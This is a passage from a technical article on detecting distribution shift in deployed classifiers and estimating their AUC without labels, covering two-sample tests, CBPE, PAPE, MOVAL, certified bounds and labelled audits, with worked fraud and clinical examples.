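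$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k}_{old,old}+\overline{k}_{new,new}-2\,\overline{k}_{old,new},$$

where each bar denotes an average over pairs of different cases. If old and new cases come from the same distribution, an old case resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the statistic is near zero.

The alarm threshold usually comes from a permutation test. The software pools the cases, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. It raises an alarm if the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. For example, if the old cases are at 0 and 1 and the new ones at 2 and 3, the statistic is 0.70. The other two ways of splitting these four cases into pairs give −0.07 and −0.63. The real split gives the highest value, but a random split would produce that value a third of the time, so four cases are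 too few to justify an alarm.

A team can also test for change by training a domain classifier to tell reference cases from deployment cases. The team labels every reference case "old" and every deployment case "new", trains the classifier on half of each set, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, accuracy should be about 50%. With 1,000 held-out cases, half old and half new, the test flags a change if accuracy is above about 53.1% or below about 46.9%. The team can then look at the cases that the classifier was most confident were new, which may help to explain the change.

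In example A, even a perfect domain classifier that used only the fraud scores would be right 50.9% of the time. Detecting such a small improvement over chance with 80% power would take about 24,000 held-out accounts, plus additional accounts for training. Testing the original inputs may reveal the new scheme much sooner. If all its accounts used a payment app that nobody had used before, 4% of accounts would have a new value for that feature, and a test on it would need only a few hundred accounts. The fraud classifier might ignore that feature, so the inputs are worth testing as well as the scores.

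### *Failing Loudly* and later comparisons

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects). In some trials they altered 10%, 50% or all of the test images by adding noise, by rotating, shifting or enlarging them, or by making small changes designed to fool a classifier. In others they removed images of one class. They repeated each trial on five random splits of the data, with 10 to 10,000 test images and a false alarm rate of 5%.

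They also varied what the tests compared. Some tests used the raw pixels, and others used a shorter summary of each image, such as the output of an autoencoder (a network that compresses images) or the class probabilities from the image classifier. The table shows the share of altered sets that some of these combinations detected.

| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
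| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on class probabilities | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on raw pixels | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| MMD on an untrained autoencoder's output | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |
| Domain classifier | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Testing each of the classifier's outputs separately, with the Bonferroni correction, worked best overall. This is convenient because a deployed classifier already produces those outputs. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests did about as well as the kernel test despite the harsh correction. They stopped the kernel test at 1,000 images because the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of cases.

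Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of change. With 1,000 images, the best method detected 84% of changes that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one image in ten. The change in Example A affects an even smaller share, 4% of accounts. The method detected the faintest noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

A reproduction, *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), came close to the original figures, with average errors of 0.03 to 0.05 for the three tests it repeated. It also reported results for the two image sets separately. With 1,000 images, all three tests detected every combination of image changes and missing classes on the digits, but only about 60% on the photographs. When images of one class were missing and nothing else had changed, MMD detected the shift in 60% of trials on the digits and 27% on the photographs.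 The Kolmogorov–Smirnov variants detected it in at most 27% and 13%. Each of these percentages comes from 15 trials, so 27% is four detections.

For ROC curves, the type of change matters as much as the detection rate. The noise and rotations are concept shifts, which can move the curve, while removing images of one class at random is only a label shift, which does not. A two-sample test can detect either kind of shift but does not distinguish between them.

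### Concept shifts that leave no trace

No test on unlabelled data can detect the change in example C, which left the distribution of the inputs exactly as it was. The proof is short. Any such test computes a statistic $T$ from the inputs and raises an alarm when $T$ exceeds some threshold $c$. If the inputs have the same distribution before and after, $T$ does too, so

$$P_{after}(T>c)=P_{before}(T>c).$$

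The left side is the power and the right side is the false alarm rate. A test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore raises an alarm 5% of the time after the change, no matter how many cases it uses. The same is true of any monitor that works from scores, since scores are functions of the inputs.

Recent papers state this limit for changes in the posterior, which they call concept drift or real drift. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) says that one can detect drift without labels only if $P(x)$ also changes. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which studies models that rank stocks, proves a version of the limit for monitors that combine predicted errors. In the simulations of *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a pure change in the posterior left every monitoring measure exactly unchanged.

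Not every concept shift is invisible. The distribution of all inputs is a mixture of the two classes,

$$P(x)=\pi\,P(x\mid y=1)+(1-\pi)\,P(x\mid y=0),$$

so if the base rate $\pi$ is constant and only one class changes, $P(x)$ must change too. To leave no trace, both classes have to change in ways that cancel exactly, as they do in example C. A change confined to the positives, as in example A, always leaves some trace, but the base rate scales it down. This is why the fraud team needed so many accounts, and why the number rose so steeply when fraud was rarer.

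### Alarms for harmless changes

Two-sample tests can also raise alarms when the classifier is no less accurate than before. Rabanser and colleagues tried them on COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from different angles. When the reference data showed the objects from one side and the new data from the other, the tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

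They even found a difference, also harmless, between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers generally treat as random samples from the same source. Many of the images the domain classifier picked out were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the sixes gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$.

Such alarms become more common as windows grow. With a million cases in each window, the threshold for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is only 0.0019, so a gap of a fifth of a percentage point between the cumulative score distributions can trigger an alarm. A p-value measures the evidence that something has changed, and with enough data that evidence will be strong even for trivial changes. A team with large windows should look at the size of the difference first.

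Rabanser and colleagues judged whether a change was harmful by labelling the cases that the domain classifier was most confident were new and measuring the original classifier's accuracy on them. They report that this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the cases. But the method needs someone who can supply correct labels quickly. The most unusual cases also aren't a random sample, so the classifier's accuracy on them is only a warning sign.

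### Estimating the base rate from the alarms

A change in the share of flagged cases may mean that the base rate has changed or that the classes themselves have. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to calculate the new base rate if only the base rate has changed. They imagine a pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January, and ask what the real rate of pneumonia is in January.

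Their method, black-box shift estimation, uses the classifier's confusion matrix from the reference data. With two classes, a new base rate $\pi'$ leads to a flagged share of

$$q=\pi'\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi')\,\mathrm{FPR}.$$

The true and false positive rates are known from the reference data and $q$ comes from the unlabelled deployment data, so

$$\pi'=\frac{q-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

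For more classes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations. The classifier need not be accurate or calibrated. In the two-class case it only has to flag positives and negatives at different rates, or the denominator is zero. The closer the two rates are, the more sampling noise the division magnifies. (Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting the paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator since the 1960s.)

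The method relies on $P(x\mid y)$ staying the same. If it does, the true and false positive rates also stay the same, and the estimated base rate is correct apart from sampling noise. For example, at the operating point with rates of 0.80 and 0.10, if the base rate rises from 1% to 10%, the flagged share rises to 17%, and the method correctly estimates the base rate as $(0.17-0.10)/0.70 = 10\%$.

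In example A the old rates are 0.586 and 0.10 and the flagged share is now 13.17%, so the estimate is

$$\pi'=\frac{0.1317-0.10}{0.586-0.10}=6.5\%.$$

The true base rate is still 10%, but the fraud team would conclude that fraud had fallen by a third when the team was missing 40% more fraud than before. More data would make the team more confident in the wrong answer. With 6,600 accounts, the 95% interval is about 4.8% to 8.2%, which excludes the true rate.

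The other examples give a similar warning.

| Example | Share flagged after the change | Estimated base rate | True base rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.2% | 6.5% | 10% | 0.856 → 0.747 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.90 → 0.70 |
| C | 17% | 10% | 10% | 0.85 → 0.683 |
| D | 27.2% | 35% | 10% | 0.856 → 0.856 |

The estimate is correct in examples B and C, where the AUC falls the most, and badly wrong in example D, where the curve is unchanged. It therefore cannot be used to tell whether the old curve is still valid.

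Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by reweighting the reference data to match the estimated base rate, then testing whether the reweighted data resemble the deployment data. If only the base rate has changed, any remaining difference should be no larger than sampling noise. On the scores in example A, this check would almost certainly miss the change. Reweighting shrinks the largest gap between the two score distributions from 0.018 to 0.0025, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need more than 500,000 accounts per window to detect a gap that small reliably. From the scores alone, a new scheme that hides among honest accounts looks almost exactly like a fall in fraud. The check may work better on the inputs if the scheme leaves other signs there.

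*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends black-box shift estimation to estimate roughly how much a changed base rate contributes to a shift. In example A, the method would attribute the whole shift to the base rate. Before relying on the estimate, a hospital or fraud team should have outside evidence, such as a recent labelled sample, that each class still looks the same as before.

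### Monitoring disagreement between models

Some newer monitors try to raise an alarm only when a change is harmful. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). The idea is that many slightly different models could fit the training data about equally well. These models should mostly agree on familiar cases, so if they start to disagree on new ones, the deployed model may be making more mistakes.

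D3M works in three stages:

1. **Train.** The team trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single one. The average over this range is the deployed model's prediction.
2. **Calibrate.** The software draws a batch of held-out reference cases and samples many alternative sets of predictions for it. For each set, it calculates the share of cases on which the alternative disagrees with the deployed model, and it records the highest share. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
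3. **Deploy.** The software does the same with a batch of unlabelled deployment cases. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it raises an alarm if the highest disagreement is above the 95th percentile of the values from calibration.

The last stage needs neither labels nor the training data, which helps hospitals that cannot keep patient records on every machine. It also needs no retraining, unlike Detectron, an earlier disagreement-based monitor.

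Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other methods on three datasets where they knew performance had dropped: heart disease records from different hospitals, a new collection of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10, and lymph node slides from different hospitals. The table gives the detection rates for batches of only 50 cases, at a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Lymph node slides |
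|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the classifier's outputs | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Domain classifier | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Detectron | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| D3M | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

On the photographs, the ordinary two-sample tests did no better than chance, while the disagreement-based monitors usually detected the problem. On the heart disease records, the domain classifier beat both of them. D3M's results there also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.33 over ten runs.

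Nguyen and colleagues then used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. They trained a model on data from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. In another experiment, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with increasing numbers of older patients. Performance clearly fell when there were many older patients, and D3M and the other methods detected the change.

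The theory behind D3M assumes that the labelling rule has not changed, so a case with given inputs still has the same label. Example C breaks this assumption, and D3M would raise an alarm there only at its false alarm rate, like any other monitor without labels. D3M is better suited to example B. If the alternative predictions follow the patients' stated risks, they disagree with the deployed model on about 10% of patients before the change and 30% afterwards. In example A, the new scheme's accounts have lower scores than the frauds they replaced, so the classifier is more confident that they are honest. Disagreement would probably fall slightly and D3M would not raise an alarm, unless the accounts differed in some other way from the network's training data.

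Even when the labelling rule stays the same, D3M can miss a harmful change. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of cases if the alternative models already disagreed as much on the reference data as they do on the new data. They recommend a more accurate base model to make this less likely. Their proof that more disagreement means more errors also has a gap. It requires disagreement to rise by at least twice an upper bound on how far the input distribution has moved, but disagreement can never rise by more than the distance moved. The evidence that D3M's alarms indicate harm therefore comes from the experiments. In those experiments, harm means a higher error rate, which a change in the base rate can cause without changing the ROC curve.

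## Estimating the AUC without labels

When a monitor raises an alarm, the team knows that the old AUC may be wrong, but not by how much. Other methods estimate the new AUC from labelled reference data and unlabelled deployment data. Any such estimate needs an assumption about the unseen labels, because the AUC can fall while the unlabelled data stay the same, as in example C. Most methods assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs, which the team can observe, has changed but the posterior has not.

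### Reweighting the reference data

The oldest of these methods, importance weighting, measures the AUC on the reference data but counts some cases more heavily than others. Each case gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{new}(x)}{p_{old}(x)},$$

so a kind of case that has become four times as common counts four times as much. A pair of one positive and one negative gets the product of their weights, and the estimate is the weighted share of pairs in the right order:

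$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}w_i\,w_j\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\right)}{\sum_i w_i\,\sum_j w_j},$$

where $i$ runs over the reference positives and $j$ over the reference negatives.

Suppose a clinic like the one in example B has a wider range of patients in its reference data: 40% have a risk of 0.1, 40% have 0.9, 10% have 0.3 and 10% have 0.7. The AUC on this data is 0.892. Later the shares swap, so 80% of patients have a risk of 0.3 or 0.7. To estimate the new AUC, the clinic gives reference patients with those two risks a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 0.25. The weighted AUC is 0.772, which is correct for the new patients if the risks are still accurate.

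Nobody knows the two densities in practice, but a domain classifier like the one in the previous section can estimate their ratio. If $h(x)$ is its probability that a case is new, the weight is

$$\hat w(x)=\frac{n_{old}}{n_{new}}\cdot\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}.$$

With equally many old and new cases, $h=0.8$ gives a weight of 4.

Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. In the clinic, a fifth of the reference patients now carry four fifths of the weight, so by the usual approximation 1,000 weighted patients give an estimate about as precise as 308 unweighted ones would. The problem is worse in example B, where no weighting can make the reference patients match the new ones, because the reference patients all have risks of 0.1 or 0.9 and the new patients all have risks of 0.3 or 0.7.

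### Treating scores as expected labels

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) uses the scores of the new cases instead. If the scores are calibrated, a patient with a score of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a positive and 0.7 of a negative. Write $c_i$ for the calibrated score of case $i$. At a threshold $t$, the expected confusion table is

$$\mathrm{TP}=\sum_{s_i>t}c_i,\quad \mathrm{FP}=\sum_{s_i>t}(1-c_i),\quad \mathrm{FN}=\sum_{s_i\le t}c_i,\quad \mathrm{TN}=\sum_{s_i\le t}(1-c_i).$$

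The estimated true positive rate is TP/(TP+FN) and the estimated false positive rate is FP/(FP+TN). Repeating this at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the estimated AUC. (Sadatsafavi and colleagues do essentially the same calculation for medical risk models.)

In example B, 50 of the 100 new patients have a score of 0.3 and the other 50 have a score of 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, the expected table has 35 true positives, 15 false positives, 15 false negatives and 35 true negatives. The true positive rate is 0.7 and the false positive rate is 0.3, so the AUC is $\tfrac12(1+0.7-0.3)=0.70$, which is correct.

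That result depends on the scores being calibrated at 0.3 and 0.7, which can't be checked on the reference data because they contain no patients with those scores. If the true risks were 0.4 and 0.6, the AUC would be 0.60 and CBPE would still return 0.70.

In example C, the new data have as many high and low scores as the reference data, so the expected table is the same as the old one. CBPE therefore estimates an AUC of 0.85 when the true AUC is 0.683, and it would make the same error even with a million cases.

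| Example | Old AUC | CBPE estimate | True new AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.856 | 0.849 | 0.747 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.683 |

CBPE does nearly as badly on example A as on example C. The new fraud has low scores, and CBPE still uses the old, smaller chance of fraud at those scores, so it counts much of the new fraud as legitimate. It estimates the base rate at 9.2% instead of 10% and detects almost none of the loss in AUC.

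### Recalibrating for the new cases

CBPE can also fail when the posterior (the risk given the inputs) has not changed, because the risk at a given score can still change. Suppose a classifier ignores age and gives half of all patients a high score and half a low one. Among younger patients, 90% of those with a high score and 10% of those with a low score have the disease. Among older patients, the figure is 50% for both scores, so the score has no predictive value for them. The two age groups are equally common in the reference data, so the calibrated scores are 0.7 and 0.3 and the AUC is 0.70.

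Now the share of older patients rises to 80% in each score group. The risk for a patient of a given age and score is unchanged, and the base rate is still 50%. But the overall risk at a high score is now $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.5=0.58$, the risk at a low score is 0.42, and the AUC has fallen to 0.58. CBPE still returns 0.70 because the distribution of scores is the same as before.

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, propose a remedy called Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE). It has five steps:

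1. Collect labelled reference cases and unlabelled new ones.
2. Train a domain classifier to tell them apart.
3. Convert its output into importance weights, using the formula above.
4. Learn a new calibration from the weighted reference cases, which maps each score to the chance of a positive in the new population.
5. Apply CBPE to the new cases with the recalibrated scores.

In the example, older reference patients get a weight of $0.8/0.5=1.6$ and younger ones $0.2/0.5=0.4$. The weighted share of positives is 0.58 among high scores and 0.42 among low scores, so PAPE returns the correct AUC of 0.58, as importance weighting would. PAPE uses the recalibrated scores only to estimate the AUC, and the deployed classifier keeps using its old ones.

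Białek and colleagues prove that for metrics that average over single cases, such as accuracy, the estimate is off by at most the average calibration error left after step 4. The theorem doesn't cover the AUC, which is an average over pairs, so the support for using PAPE to estimate the AUC comes from experiments.

### How well PAPE did on census data

Białek and colleagues presented the paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Three of its four authors worked at NannyML, which sells monitoring software, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

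They used five prediction tasks from the US census, including income, employment and public health insurance, in each of the 50 states. For every task and state, they trained five kinds of classifier on data from 2015, used 2016 as the reference, and divided 2017 and 2018 into batches of 2,000 people. They dropped cases with too little reference data or a classifier worse than chance, which left 959 combinations of dataset and model, with 36,557 batches. They then compared each estimated AUC with the AUC measured from the labels.

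The errors in the table are in units of sampling noise, meaning the standard deviation of the AUC across random samples of 2,000 reference cases.

| Method | Average error in AUC | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the old AUC still holds | 1.45 | 2.30 |
| Reverse testing | 1.85 | 4.29 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.90 | 3.52 |
| Difference of confidence | 1.37 | 2.75 |
| CBPE | 1.07 | 1.68 |
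| Importance weighting | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| PAPE | 0.99 | 1.45 |

Reverse testing trains a second model on the new cases, using the classifier's own predictions as labels, and tests that model on the reference data. Of the two methods below it, one uses the classifier's average confidence and the other uses the share of cases above a confidence threshold. Both were designed to estimate accuracy, and there is no strong reason to expect them to work for AUC. Here, keeping the old AUC would have given a better estimate on average than reverse testing or thresholded confidence.

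Even if the AUC never changed, the average error would be about 0.8 units of noise, because the AUC measured on each batch is noisy. PAPE is therefore quite close to the best possible result, but its lead over importance weighting is small. If the AUC varies by 0.01 between samples, the difference in average error is 0.0007. Białek and colleagues found that PAPE's advantage grew when performance had changed a lot, and that the old figure was accurate enough when the change was within two units of noise.

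These conditions favour PAPE because census tables have few columns, which makes the density ratio easier to estimate, and the reference data were only one or two years old. In slides about the work, Białek and colleagues state that PAPE "is not guaranteed to work" if the posterior changes or if new inputs fall outside the range of the reference data. The paper states more strongly that PAPE will not work if the posterior changes.

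PAPE doesn't suit Example C, because the posterior has changed. It doesn't suit the new fraud scheme in Example A either. If the scheme's accounts resemble accounts in the reference data, the chance of fraud at those inputs has risen. If they have a feature that no earlier account had, such as a new payment app, they lie outside the reference range. PAPE could help if the scheme were an old one that had grown, and if the classifier had ignored features that already distinguished the scheme's accounts from honest ones in the reference data.

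### Separating a changed population from a broken pipeline

A fault in the software that prepares the inputs can break the assumption of a constant posterior even when people's behavior hasn't changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Subscribers who rarely listen are more likely to cancel. If a faulty database join sets the listening time of active users to zero, many users with a recorded zero are unlikely to leave, so the posterior probability of leaving at that input falls.

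Importance weighting wrongly treats a failed join as a rise in inactive users. In a simulation where behaviour really changed, its average error in estimating the F1-score was 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When the join failed instead, its error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault on the labelled reference data. If a field is missing for 60% of new cases, the software blanks it in 60% of the reference cases and fills the gaps as the live system would. It then weights the reference cases to match the new population, using only inputs the fault did not affect. Finally, it runs the classifier on the weighted cases and computes the AUC from their known labels. For the Boston hospital that changed its measurement codes, this would mean applying the new coding to the old patients' records.

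They tested the method on the twelve TableShift datasets, the streaming data and a set of consumer loans. The differences between the reference and new populations were real, but the faults were simulated. The table gives the average error in AUC.

| Data | Simulated fault | Old AUC | Importance weighting | Fault and population together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | Missing values | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
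| TableShift | Changed coding | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| Streaming | Missing values | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.055 |
| Streaming | Outdated values | 0.145 | 0.064 | 0.066 |
| Streaming | Changed coding | 0.152 | 0.069 | 0.060 |
| Loans | Missing values | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| Loans | Changed coding | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.011 |

Reproducing both changes gave the smallest error in all but one row. But on the streaming data, the remaining error is about half the loss in example A, so an estimate there could miss a serious decline.

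In the main experiments, Leest and colleagues also gave the method information on which faults they had introduced. A real team would have to identify the faults from its logs, and in a further test the errors grew as more faults went unidentified. The method also assumes that, among cases with the same values for the unaffected inputs, the other inputs and the labels are distributed as before. In a twelve-week demonstration on the streaming data, the estimate missed a sharp drop in performance in week eight, when the share of subscribers leaving had almost doubled. The drop occurred even without the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown.

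### Calibrating each class separately

Neural network scores are often too confident, and a single correction for all classes can hide errors in the rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with MOVAL, a tool that learns a separate correction for each predicted class.

One version divides the network's raw outputs by a number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme. The usual approach picks one temperature so that average confidence matches overall accuracy on the reference data, while MOVAL picks one for each class. To estimate AUC, MOVAL chooses the corrections so that the estimated AUC for each class is as close as possible to the measured AUC. The MOVAL Ensemble averages the probabilities from three such estimators.

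Li and colleagues tested it on three image classification tasks under 197 different shifts. Two tasks used small photographs with artificial damage, from classifiers trained with few examples of some classes. The third used photographs of skin lesions, with a classifier trained on one collection and tested on seven others. Class-specific corrections reduced the average error in AUC from 0.092 to 0.060. In a separate comparison, the ensemble had an error of 0.081, against 0.103 for the best existing method. (The averages are presumably not over the same things, because otherwise the best existing method would be worse than the average one.)

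An error of 0.06 or more is large for an AUC, which usually lies between 0.5 and 1. The calculation is also coarse, since it uses only five thresholds per class. The paper's formula for the true positive rate divides by the number of cases above the threshold, so it gives the expected precision instead. The confusion table given for CBPE is a better basis for anyone writing their own version.

MOVAL and PAPE suit different changes. Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for images of similar patients from a different scanner or site. They advise against relying on it when the population or the meaning of the labels has changed, and they recommend checking a small labelled sample when the shift is severe. PAPE is meant for changes in the population.

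### A guaranteed minimum

A team unwilling to assume that the posterior is constant can ask how low the AUC could fall if the classes have changed by no more than a stated amount. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* answers this for changes measured by the Hellinger distance,

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{1-\int\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\,dx},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For a sense of scale, two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 are at a distance of 0.10 if their means are 0.28 apart.

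Suppose neither class has moved by more than $\rho$. The AUC depends on pairs, and the distribution of pairs can then have moved by at most $\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}$. Write $A$ for the old AUC and $a=(1-\rho^2)^2$. Applying the paper's bound to the share of wrongly ordered pairs and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{new}\ge\left(a\sqrt{A}-\sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{1-A}\right)^2,$$

as long as $\rho$ is small enough that the expression in brackets is not negative. The bound needs no access to the inside of the classifier and holds for every change of that size, including one designed to do the most damage. For the fraud team's old AUC of 0.856 it gives:

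| Largest movement of either class | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.779 |
| 0.10 | 0.691 |
| 0.17 | 0.556 |
| 0.20 | 0.497 |

In example A, the scores of the positives moved by 0.17 and those of the negatives not at all. The bound guarantees an AUC of about 0.56 and the true value is 0.747, so the guarantee holds but is too loose to be of much use. At a distance of 0.20 it no longer rules out a classifier that ranks at random. (The old AUC is itself an estimate. The paper widens its bounds to allow for this, so that they hold with 99% probability.)

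The harder problem is choosing $\rho$. The bound needs the distance each class has moved, and measuring that requires knowing each new case's class. The paper notes that under covariate shift the joint distribution moves as far as the input distribution, a distance that unlabelled data could in principle reveal, but it calls estimating this distance from real data largely an open problem. One of its experiments, on coloured images of digits, avoids the difficulty by mixing two known sets of images in chosen proportions.

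The distance between the old and new inputs is not a safe substitute for $\rho$. In example C that distance is zero even though the positives have moved by 0.23, so a team that used it would certify an AUC of 0.85. A team with labels for several past years can do better by measuring how far each class moved from one year to the next and setting $\rho$ somewhat above the largest value, though next year's movement could still exceed it.

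### When to report an estimate

An estimate is worth reporting when the team has a reason, from outside the unlabelled data, to believe the assumption behind it. A constant posterior is plausible when a hospital starts receiving different patients but the disease, the tests and the definition of a positive stay the same. It is a poor assumption for fraud or malware, where people change their behaviour to look harmless.

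The new cases should also resemble cases in the reference data. If the domain classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, or a few reference cases have most of the weight, the team should withhold the estimate. The team can test the method on earlier periods whose labels have since arrived and publish the typical error next to the new estimate. That error can still mislead if little changed during those periods, as the streaming example suggests.

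The assumption belongs next to the number, in words that a doctor or fraud investigator can question:

| Method | Assumption to print beside the estimate |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting, PAPE | Cases with the same inputs are as likely to be positive as in the reference data, which include every kind of new case |
| CBPE | Cases with the same score are as likely to be positive as in the reference data |
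| Reproducing faults | The team has identified every fault, and cases with the same unaffected inputs are otherwise as before |
| MOVAL | The cases and the meaning of the labels are as before, and the scores are as reliable as on the reference data |
| Guaranteed minimum | Neither class has moved further than the stated distance |

The clinic in example B could report that it estimated an AUC of 0.70 without new labels, that the estimate assumes the predicted risks of 0.3 and 0.7 are correct, and that the reference data contained no patients with these risks. Readers would then know which assumption to check, and a few dozen labelled patients at each risk would be enough to expose a large error.

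## Measuring the curve again with new labels

A team that doubts its old AUC can label some new cases and measure the AUC again on them. Unlike the label-free estimators, this method needs no assumption about how the classes have changed. With enough labels, it can detect any concept shift that worsens the curve, including the one in example C, which can't be detected from unlabelled data. The hard part is getting enough labels, and for the right cases.

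### How many labels an audit needs

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published the usual formula for the standard error of an AUC in 1982. For an AUC of $A$ measured on $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives,

$$SE^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both score above the same random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. The formula includes them because pairs that share a case are not independent. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$, so a team can plan an audit using only the expected AUC and the number of cases in each class.

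Suppose the fraud team in example A labels 500 random accounts, of which 50 are fraudulent. With $A=0.856$, $Q_1=0.748$ and $Q_2=0.790$, the standard error of the AUC is 0.034. If the AUC has not changed, 95% of such audits will give an AUC between 0.789 and 0.923. If it has fallen to 0.747, about 84% of audits will give an AUC below 0.789, compared with about a third if it has fallen by only 0.05.

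| Labelled accounts | Standard error at 0.856 | Chance of detecting a fall of 0.05 | Chance of detecting a fall to 0.747 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random (50 frauds) | 0.034 | 33% | 84% |
| 2,000 at random (200 frauds) | 0.017 | 80% | over 99% |
| 250 frauds and 250 honest accounts | 0.017 | 80% | over 99% |

(The approximation is cautious here. Working out $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ exactly for the normal scores of example A gives a standard error of 0.027 for the first row. Statistical software often estimates them from the data, by a method that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988.)

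Labels are far more informative than unlabelled scores. The best test on the fraud scores needed about 6,600 accounts per window to detect the new scheme 80% of the time. In example C, 500 labels would reveal the fall from 0.85 to 0.683 almost every time.

The old AUC is also an estimate, but these figures don't include its error. When the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{SE_{old}^2+SE_{new}^2}$. If the old AUC also came from 500 accounts with 50 frauds, the difference has to exceed $1.96\sqrt{0.034^2+0.034^2}=0.095$ to be significant at the 5% level. The fall of 0.109 in example A is only slightly larger than that, and the chance of detecting it drops from 84% to about 60%. A small reference set therefore limits how small a change any later audit can reliably detect, however many new labels the team collects.

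The audit should also use the old definition of a positive and the old way of counting cases, since a new definition alone changed the sepsis model's AUC by 0.09. It should report the true and false positive rates at the current threshold, because two curves can cross and still have the same area. With 50 frauds, the standard error of a true positive rate of 0.586 is 0.07, so the fall to 0.417 in example A would usually show in that rate too.

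### Choosing which cases to label

The balanced sample in the last row of the table needs a quarter of the labels, but the team can't draw it directly because it doesn't know which accounts are fraudulent until it labels them. Finding 250 frauds by labelling accounts at random would take about 2,500 labels.

The team knows every account's score, so it can label high-scoring accounts more often than low-scoring ones, record each account's chance of selection $\pi(x)$, and give each labelled account the weight $1/\pi(x)$. An account with a 1% chance of selection stands for 100 accounts like it. The weighted AUC uses the same formula as importance weighting, with these weights in place of the density ratio.

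The weights are essential. Suppose that after the new scheme appears, the team labels 250 accounts above its threshold and 250 below. It should find about 79 frauds above and 17 below. Ignoring the weights, it would conclude that the classifier catches 79 of 96 frauds, or 82%. But only 13.2% of accounts are above the threshold, so each labelled account below it stands for 6.6 times as many accounts as one above. The weighted rate is

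$$\frac{79.2\times0.132}{79.2\times0.132+16.8\times0.868}=0.417,$$

which is correct.

The sample contains nearly twice as many frauds as a random one, but the standard error of the true positive rate falls only from 0.070 to 0.062. Most of the uncertainty comes from the frauds below the threshold, which are few and carry large weights. Labelling about 140 accounts above the threshold and 360 below would reduce the standard error to 0.057. Putting nearly all the labels on high-scoring accounts is also a poor way to look for concept shift, because new kinds of positives tend to score low. Every account needs some chance of selection, whatever its score, because weighting cannot make up for accounts that could never be sampled.

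### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled cases

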